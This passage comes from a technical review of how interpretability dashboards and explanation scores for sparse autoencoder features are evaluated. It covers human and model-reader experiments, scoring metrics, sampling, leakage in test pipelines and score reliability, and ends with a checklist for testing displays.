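Colin and colleagues then designed two tasks with no wrong option to eliminate and applied them to nearly 6,000 SAE features from six vision transformers. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine maximal photographs and a heat map of where the feature was active in each photograph, but no minimal images.

In the pointing task, participants clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. The researchers scored each click using a heat map of the new photograph. They first worked out what share $p$ of the map's pixels had a lower value than the clicked one, and did the same for the map's average value, giving $p_\mu$. The score is

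$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A click scores 1 on the hottest pixel and 0.5 on a pixel with the average value. If 70% of the pixels are below average, a click on a pixel hotter than 85% of the others scores 0.75.

Random clicks wouldn't average 0.5 on most features, although Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as the chance level. In the example, 70% of random clicks would land below the average value and score 0.25 on average, and the other 30% would average 0.75, giving an overall average of 0.40. The overall average would be lower still for a feature confined to a small spot, because more of the pixels would be below the average value. The scale therefore makes small, sharply defined features look slightly harder to predict than they are.

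In the describing task, participants wrote a short description of the feature and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers gave each description two scores. Plausibility measures how well the description matches the active parts of the nine photographs, using CLIP, the model that compares images with text. Plausibility scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35, and mismatched descriptions and images average 0.19. Agreement measures the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

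The researchers recruited about 440 people and analysed roughly 13,400 responses from the 377 who passed their checks. The table shows each model's median score, except for confidence, which is an average. Two models learned from labelled images, two from images with captions, and two from images alone.

| Model | Learned from | Pointing (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
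| ViT-B | Labels | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S (smaller) | Labels | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | Captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | Images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | Captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | Images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The two models trained on labels did best on all three measures of understanding. The other four, which are at least as large, are general-purpose models that people build many applications on. None of the three measures correlated significantly with how well a model classified images or divided them into objects, though six models are too few to rule out a correlation.

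ViT-B's lead is less secure than it looks in the table. When the researchers scored the same clicks with a second kind of heat map, ViT-B still came first with 73.8, but DINOv3 scored 72.4 and CLIP 72.2. ViT-S fell to fourth with 69.2. ViT-B's lead on the descriptions was more robust. CLIP's scores for the descriptions might have been biased towards certain models, so the researchers repeated the scoring with six other image-and-text models. ViT-B stayed ahead of the four general-purpose models every time.

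The features in the pointing task were each among the three most important for a model's classification of a photograph, and the task seems to have used those same photographs as test images. If so, someone who ignored the examples and clicked on the main object would often have been right. In the 2021 study, a group that saw no reference images scored 60%. The pointing study had no such group, so it's unclear how much of ViT-B's score of 86 came from the examples.

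The plausibility score has a different problem because it compares a description with the same nine photographs the participant just saw. By that standard, "command-line shells" would be a perfect description of the top five "shell" snippets. Only the pointing task requires people to predict anything about a new image, and even then they already know that the feature is active somewhere in it.

### Confident mistakes

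People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the model that came last in pointing and agreement and second to last in plausibility. Their confidence didn't fall when their understanding did. But confidence differed between the models by only 0.3 on a five-point scale, which is too little to show that DINOv2 is especially misleading. Colin and colleagues add that other researchers have treated DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable representations.

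The 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues gives more detail because each answer was either right or wrong. People's confident answers were correct more often than their hesitant ones for almost all the models when the references were photographs, but for two models at most when they were synthetic images. Confidence may therefore be a useful guide to how accurate people's answers are only with some kinds of example.

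For a dashboard, this means that asking visitors whether they understand a feature is a poor substitute for testing them.

### Do minimal images teach or give the answer away?

Colin and colleagues regard elimination as a flaw in the forced choice. The score is meant to show whether people understand what a unit responds to, but a participant who only knows that it isn't a corn detector can still earn points. How many points people can earn this way depends on the model, which makes comparisons between models unfair. The pairing is also artificial, because the wrong option always comes from the same end of the range as the minimal images and people can match it to them. Someone using a dashboard usually has a single new text in mind, and no one chose it to resemble the examples.

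The control experiment could also be evidence that negative examples help. Participants learned almost nothing from the middle-ranked photographs, yet they predicted ResNet-50's units better than chance, so they must have learned something true about the units from the minimal images. This fits the 2020 finding that adding minimal images tended to raise accuracy. For some units, the minimal images may even explain as much as the maximal ones. Hesse and colleagues found units that certain features suppress, and a person who knows that corn suppresses a unit knows more about it than someone who has only seen the images that activate it most.

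These readings are compatible. Minimal images contain information, but the forced choice exaggerates how useful it is, because the wrong option in every question is an image to which that information applies. Suppose the minimal images for a unit all belong to a few kinds that make up 1% of ordinary photographs. If the wrong option were a random photograph, knowing about those kinds would help with about one question in a hundred. The control experiment is therefore poor evidence that a dashboard should include minimal examples.

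It says even less about near misses, because a minimal image usually looks nothing like the unit's favourites.

An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping the references fixed and changing the wrong option. If minimal images help only when the wrong option comes from the bottom of the range, people are mostly matching. If minimal images also help people reject photographs that look like the ones that activate the unit most, people have learned something more general.

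For SAE features, the minimal end of the range needs a different definition. In the 2020 study, the researchers measured channels before the step that sets negative values to zero, so the channels had values below zero. An SAE feature's activation is exactly zero on nearly every input, so a dashboard would have to rank its minimal examples by the value before zeroing, as in the search for suppressing text described earlier.

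### What the experiments left unchanged

These studies compared photographs with synthetic images, one image with nine, displays with and without minimal images, and sharp photographs with partly blurred ones. In every study, the photographs that illustrated what a unit responds to came from the very top of its activation range. No study compared a varied selection with a repetitive one for the same unit. None added criticisms, near misses or examples of moderate strength, or printed the activations beside the examples. The only evidence on criticisms is the 2016 pilot study, in which four people sorted animals into groups.

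In the 2020 study, Borowski and colleagues often found very diverse reference images for the units that people found hardest. This diversity came from the units rather than from a selection rule, so it isn't evidence against choosing varied examples. When a unit has several meanings, the images that activate it most strongly are varied, and the unit is hard to predict whichever of them people see. To find out whether variety helps, researchers would have to make two displays for the same unit, one with nine similar images and one with images of each meaning.

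They would also need a test whose correct answers don't all come from the top of the unit's activation range. When every correct answer does, a list of top examples is the best preparation, and people shown a display that gives half its space to weaker examples could score lower even if they learned more about the unit as a whole.

Such an experiment would be affordable. Researchers would need about 290 answers per display to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80%, if the answers were independent. In practice they would need somewhat more, because each person answers several questions. In 2023, Zimmermann and colleagues collected 30 answers for each unit in each condition, or about 2,500 per model. They paid participants around $15 an hour, and the whole study cost about $12,000 in payments and fees.

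The answers should come from many units. In a pilot with 80 units from DINOv2, Colin and colleagues found that testing 30 of the units fully gave a more stable estimate for the whole model than testing all 80 with three trials on a single image. This supports measuring an average over many units, but it doesn't show whether one particular page works. With 30 answers for a single unit and 80% accuracy, the standard error is about seven percentage points, so only a large improvement would be detectable.

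There is hardly any evidence on text. None of the four studies used it, SAEExplainer's annotators read descriptions instead of examples, and the studies of SAEfarer and ConceptViz didn't measure how well people could predict activations.

Some of the findings from images may not carry over to text. People can take in nine photographs at a glance, and the crowd workers in the 2021 study needed about four to nine seconds per question. Eighteen snippets of 32 tokens would take about two minutes to read, so the advantage of a fuller display could shrink or disappear as readers skim. The finding that experts do no better than other people is also doubtful for text. Almost anyone can see what nine photographs of dogs have in common, but a reader who has never used a command line may not notice what connects bash, SSH and POSIX.

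## Choosing test items and using models as test readers

An experiment on text would need to test readers on new snippets, because readers could answer from memory if the snippets came from the display. The choice of new snippets can determine which display scores best. Those from the top of the activation range are only slightly better than reused ones, because readers whose description of the feature is too narrow will still get them right.

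### What a test on top activations measures

Researchers often test a written description by showing people the inputs that activate a unit most and asking whether the description fits them. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{B(a)\cdot B(c)}{\lVert B(a)\rVert_1}$$

Here $B(a)$ has a 1 for every input on which the unit is highly active and a 0 for the rest. $B(c)$ has a 1 for every input that at least half of the raters think fits the description. Recall is therefore the share of highly activating inputs that fit the description. It doesn't depend on how many other inputs fit, so it can't show that a description is too broad. In the paper's example, "pet" and "animal" both get a recall of 1 for a unit that responds to pets, even though "animal" also fits the test images of a bear, a monkey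 and a flamingo.

Suppose a test of the "shell" feature uses its ten snippets and ten inactive texts. Two of the inactive texts are about shell companies, three are about computing but don't contain the word "shell", and five are about other things. An explanation's precision is the share of the texts fitting it that activate the feature. Its intersection over union (IoU) is the number of texts that both fit it and activate the feature, divided by the number that do at least one.

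| Description | Recall on the top five | Recall on all ten | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the word 'shell', except in finance" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "the word 'shell' in any sense" | 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| "command-line shells" | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "English sentences" | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "text about computing" | 1 | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.38 |

All five descriptions get a perfect score on the top five snippets. The same measures can score a display if $B(c)$ records which texts a reader who has studied the display expects to activate the feature.

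To test which measures are sound, Oikarinen and colleagues damaged correct descriptions in two ways. They deleted half of the "fits" labels at random, or added random ones until there were twice as many. A sound measure should fall in both cases. Recall fell for 99% of units after the deletions but for none after the additions. Of the 18 measures tested, only Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, intersection over union (IoU), the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) and the area under the precision-recall curve passed both tests.

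Measures that average over active and inactive inputs separately can overrate a description when the feature is rare. Suppose that 1,000 texts in a million activate a feature, and a description fits all of them and 1,000 others. Half of the texts it fits do not activate the feature, but its balanced accuracy is 99.95%, because the 1,000 false alarms are a tiny share of the inactive texts. Its F1 score, by contrast, is 0.67.

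A sound measure can also fail on badly chosen test items. Oikarinen and colleagues checked how reliably each measure ranked correct descriptions above incorrect ones, using units whose function they already knew. Correlation did best when they used all the inputs, averaging 0.88 out of 1. It fell to 0.66, slightly below recall, when they used 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 random ones. Random inputs, like the random inactive texts discussed earlier, rarely reveal that a description is too broad.

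### Sampling the informative items

Asking about every input would solve the problem, but it costs too much. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, put the price at about $600 for one description of one unit, with three people labelling each image. They reduced it with importance sampling, which draws informative inputs more often and then gives each one less weight. Their estimate of the correlation from $m$ sampled inputs is

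$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\bar a(x_i)\,\bar c(x_i)$$

where $\bar a$ is the activation and $\bar c$ the label, each with its mean subtracted and divided by its standard deviation. The probability of drawing $x_i$ is $p(x_i)$ in a plain random draw and $q(x_i)$ in the draw actually used. The ideal $q$ is proportional to the size of $\bar a\,\bar c$, but nobody knows the labels before people have given them. The researchers used the guesses of SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, and added a small constant so that every image had some chance of selection.

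In a simplified example of how the weights work, a tester splits a corpus of 100,000 texts into those that contain "shell" and those that don't, then draws about 50 texts from each group for a 100-text test.

| | Texts with "shell" | Other texts |
|---|---|---|
| In the corpus | 1,000 | 99,000 |
| In the test | 50 | 50 |
| Weight, $p/q$ | 0.02 | 1.98 |
| Corpus texts that each test text represents | 20 | 1,980 |

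A plain random draw of 100 texts would contain one "shell" text on average, and none at all 37% of the time. Suppose that 30 of the 50 "shell" texts in the weighted test activate the feature, while the other 20, which are about shell companies, do not, and neither does any text in the second group. A reader who expects the feature to activate on all the "shell" texts and only those has a precision of 0.6. If the reader also expects it to activate on one text in the second group, the unweighted precision hardly changes (30/51, or 0.59), but the weighted precision falls to 600/2,980, or 0.20, because that text represents 1,980 texts. Since one answer can change the estimate this much, the tester should draw more texts from the second group before relying on it.

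In simulations and a small study with paid raters, Oikarinen and colleagues needed about 30 times fewer labels than with plain random sampling to reach a similar error. When no model is available to guess the labels, they suggest sampling inputs in proportion to the squared activation. This would suit a test for missed cases, but it would rarely select inactive texts that a reader might wrongly expect to activate the feature. The near-miss searches described earlier could find those texts.

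They saved a further factor of about five by correcting for careless raters, who were wrong 13% of the time. At that error rate, if 1% of images show a concept and two raters both report it in an image, there is only a 31% chance that it is there. But this correction doesn't belong in a test of displays, because the tester wants to measure readers' mistakes.

Oikarinen and colleagues then compared five ways of describing units in two image models, using 100 units from each model. The method that fits its descriptions to the whole activation range had the highest average correlation, 0.19. Three of the others scored about 0.12, and the fourth scored 0.16. The researchers think that focusing on the strongest activations makes descriptions too specific, but the methods also differ in other ways.

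### A model compares five displays

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, come closest to directly comparing displays for the same units. They trained SAEs on two image models and four image collections (two of birds, one of cars, and ImageNet). For each of the eight combinations, they tested 1,000 features, using five pairs of new images per feature. GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, was given a display and predicted which image in each pair activated the feature more.

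The pairs were harder than those in the human forced-choice studies. The two images in each pair had to be more similar than 99% of random pairs, and one had to activate the feature at least six times as strongly as the other. The table shows accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

| Display | Average of the eight combinations | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Written description based on top images | 63.6% | 59.0–74.1% |
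| Top images | 66.8% | 61.0–74.7% |
| Top images and reconstructions | 67.5% | 63.8–72.3% |
| Top and bottom images | 71.7% | 67.9–76.9% |
| Top images, bottom images and reconstructions | 72.7% | 69.2–76.2% |

Adding bottom images, on which the feature was least active, raised accuracy in all eight combinations, by five points on average. The gain was about six points on birds and cars but only two on ImageNet, possibly because a bottom image from a collection of birds still shows a bird, which makes it rather like a near miss, whereas one from ImageNet could show almost anything. Since the test pairs looked alike, elimination probably explains less of the gain than it would in the human studies. But adding bottom images also made the display larger, and Gu and colleagues didn't compare it with a display that had the same number of extra top images.

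The reconstructions show what happens when the feature's activation changes inside the network. For each image patch where the feature is most active, the method adds $(\gamma-1)\,z\,\mathbf{w}$ to the patch's internal state, where $z$ is the activation, $\mathbf{w}$ is the feature's direction and $\gamma$ is the factor that multiplies the activation. Another network then turns the altered states back into an image. For one feature, the top and bottom images suggested pale tail feathers, but they were also consistent with the tail's pose or with being in flight. Increasing the activation made the tail whiter in the reconstructions.

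On average, the reconstructions added only about one point. When the researchers ran the altered images through the original model, the feature moved in the intended direction 64% of the time, so many reconstructions may have been misleading. The small gain is weak evidence about minimal pairs, whose activations are real measurements.

The model might have done well by matching images without identifying what the feature represented. To check, Gu and colleagues had it write descriptions from the different displays, then answer using only those descriptions. On 200 bird features, accuracy was 62.9% with descriptions based on top images and 67.3% with descriptions based on both top and bottom images, so the bottom images improved the descriptions too.

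The absolute scores are less reliable than the differences between displays. With top images alone, the score for the same kind of feature was 66.3% in the main experiment, but 70.6% and 63.4% in two smaller experiments with 200 features each. That spread is larger than the average gain from bottom images, so different displays should always be compared on the same test items.

### Tests without a written description

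Some automatic tests measure how easily a unit's examples can be told apart from others, without using a description. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, scored a unit by the average similarity of its top five images. They also simulated the forced choice with a program that picks the test image closer to any of nine top images. Its choices matched people's fairly well in the early layers of one network, with an area under the curve of up to 0.71, but not in later layers.

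Similarity among the top images is a poor guide to the rest of the range. With the earlier similarities for "shell", any two of the top five snippets have a similarity of 0.8, while the average over all pairs of the ten is 0.32. Choosing examples to maximise such a score would produce the most repetitive display possible.

*Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) uses intruder detection for text. The reader sees five snippets of 32 tokens, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The four activating snippets come from the same decile of the activation range. The researchers tested themselves on 105 features and were right 64% of the time, and 78% for the highest deciles. The features that were easy or hard for them tended to be so for Claude Sonnet 3.5 too, with a rank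 correlation of 0.83.

The method tests features rather than displays, and it can overrate a feature with several meanings. If each meaning has its own part of the activation range, as in "shell", the four snippets from one decile will share a meaning and the intruder will be obvious. A second experiment comes closer to detecting this problem. All five snippets activated the feature, but one came from a different decile. When four came from the top decile and one from the bottom, Llama 3.1 70B found the odd one 51% of the time, so for many features, weak examples look different from strong ones. When four were weak and one was strong, the model did worse than chance, at about 13%, perhaps because the weak ones had too little in common.

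These tests are attractive because a model can answer thousands of questions cheaply. An earlier version of *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) compares several automatic scores with people's results on the intruder task.

| Automatic score | Correlation with people's intruder scores |
|---|---|
| Intruder detection by a language model | 0.84 |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.50 |
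| Similarity of example embeddings | 0.48 |

The model agreed most with people when both did the same task. But these correlations are across features, so they don't show that the display that helps a model most would also help a person most. For instance, a model might do best with a long display that people would only skim. Before relying on a model to choose between displays, researchers should check that people rank at least a few of them in the same order.

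### Answers hidden in the test items

Readers can sometimes get test questions right without understanding the feature, because the way a pipeline prepares the items gives away the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) looked for such clues in public scoring data. In fuzzing, the reader judges whether the marked tokens in a snippet fit the explanation. Neuronpedia's stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features used 17-token snippets, and in 91% of the activating snippets, the token with the strongest activation was exactly in the middle. The inactive snippets had marks in other places and had more marks, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in the activating snippets.

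Answering "yes" whenever the middle token was marked gave a balanced accuracy of 0.98, while the language models that had read the explanations scored 0.84. The stored data don't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks on the inactive snippets were instead in random places, the middle-token rule would score 0.88, which isn't clearly better than the models. A rule that only counts the marks, and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.97.

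Other pipelines have different clues. EleutherAI's delphi no longer centres its snippets by default, but it always marks the same position in the inactive ones. The order of a list can also predict the answers. OpenAI's 2023 benchmark, in which GPT-4 predicted the activation of each token, lists each neuron's five strongest texts first. Predicting activity throughout those five and nowhere else gives an average correlation of 0.23 with the real activations, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4's predictions. (GPT-4 didn't see the texts in this order, so it couldn't have used the clue.)

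Chen also found that delphi uses the same random seed to draw examples for the explanation and for the test. As a result, 10 of the 50 test examples for each feature had already been used to write the explanation. This would be a serious problem in a comparison of displays. A reader who remembers those 10 and gets 70% of the others right would score 76%. The extra six points are more than the gain from adding bottom images in the experiment by Gu and colleagues.

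The clues don't prove that published scores are wrong. In the few items where the middle-token clue pointed to the wrong answer, the language models rarely chose that answer. Chen also used a commercial model to score 49 features on the stored snippets and on new ones without that clue. The average correlation fell from 0.48 on the stored snippets to 0.33 on the new ones, but the two sets also differed in length and in the mix of active and inactive text. Both sets of scores ranked the features in a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

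A better way to test whether a reader is using the explanation is to swap in another feature's explanation and see whether the score drops sharply. On the new snippets, it fell from 0.33 to 0.01. Displays can be tested the same way, by showing some readers another feature's page or no page at all.

Chen cut the new snippets at random places around the strongest token, so the token's position was no longer a clue. For fuzzing, Chen proposes marking each inactive snippet in the same places as a random activating one, but hasn't tested this. In a test of displays, leaving the new snippets unmarked could avoid the problem.

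Anyone recalculating activations for test snippets should also include the special token that marks the beginning of a text if the SAE was trained with it. The median correlation between Chen's results and Neuronpedia's values was 0.08 without the token and 0.98 with it. When the token is missing, the first real token takes on the unusually large internal values that the special token normally has.

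### The luck of the draw

A test without such clues can still give a different result each time. Van der Ben and colleagues studied four scores and two models. Across all of them, the corpus, the random draw, the model that wrote the explanation and the explanation's wording together accounted for more of the variation than the SAE type did.

They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 would mean each feature gets the same score every time, and they treated values below 0.5 as poor.

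| What changed between runs | Detection, Pythia-160M | Detection, Apertus-8B | Fuzzing, Pythia-160M | Fuzzing, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw of examples | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.16 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.24 | 0.27 |

Rewording an explanation had little effect on detection scores, but drawing new examples changed most features' scores. Fuzzing was unreliable in every row. The explanations remained similar even when the scores changed, so comparing explanations wouldn't have revealed the problem.

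Averaging a score over several draws makes it more reliable. If the draws are independent, raising reliability from 0.18 to 0.75 takes about 14 draws, and raising it from 0.07 to 0.75 takes about 40. Using the same items to compare two displays also removes some of the noise. These figures are approximate because the study used only one scoring model and at most 267 features per condition.

### A checklist for testing displays

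1. Set aside the test texts before choosing any examples. Remove copies and near-copies of anything that appears on a display.
2. Draw activating texts from the whole range, with some from every known meaning. Add near misses and random inactive text.
3. Record each text's chance of selection and weight the answers accordingly. Report correlation or the F1 score, and list missed activations and false alarms separately.
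4. Cut active and inactive texts in the same way, leave them unmarked and shuffle their order.
5. Give every display the same test texts and the same reading budget. Assign people to displays at random, and start a fresh session for each test with a model.
6. Include readers who see no display and readers who see another feature's display. Also report the best score that a simple rule can get without using the display.
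7. Repeat the test with several draws of both the examples and the test texts, and report how much the results vary.
8. If the readers are models, have people take part of the test and check that the displays come out in the same order.
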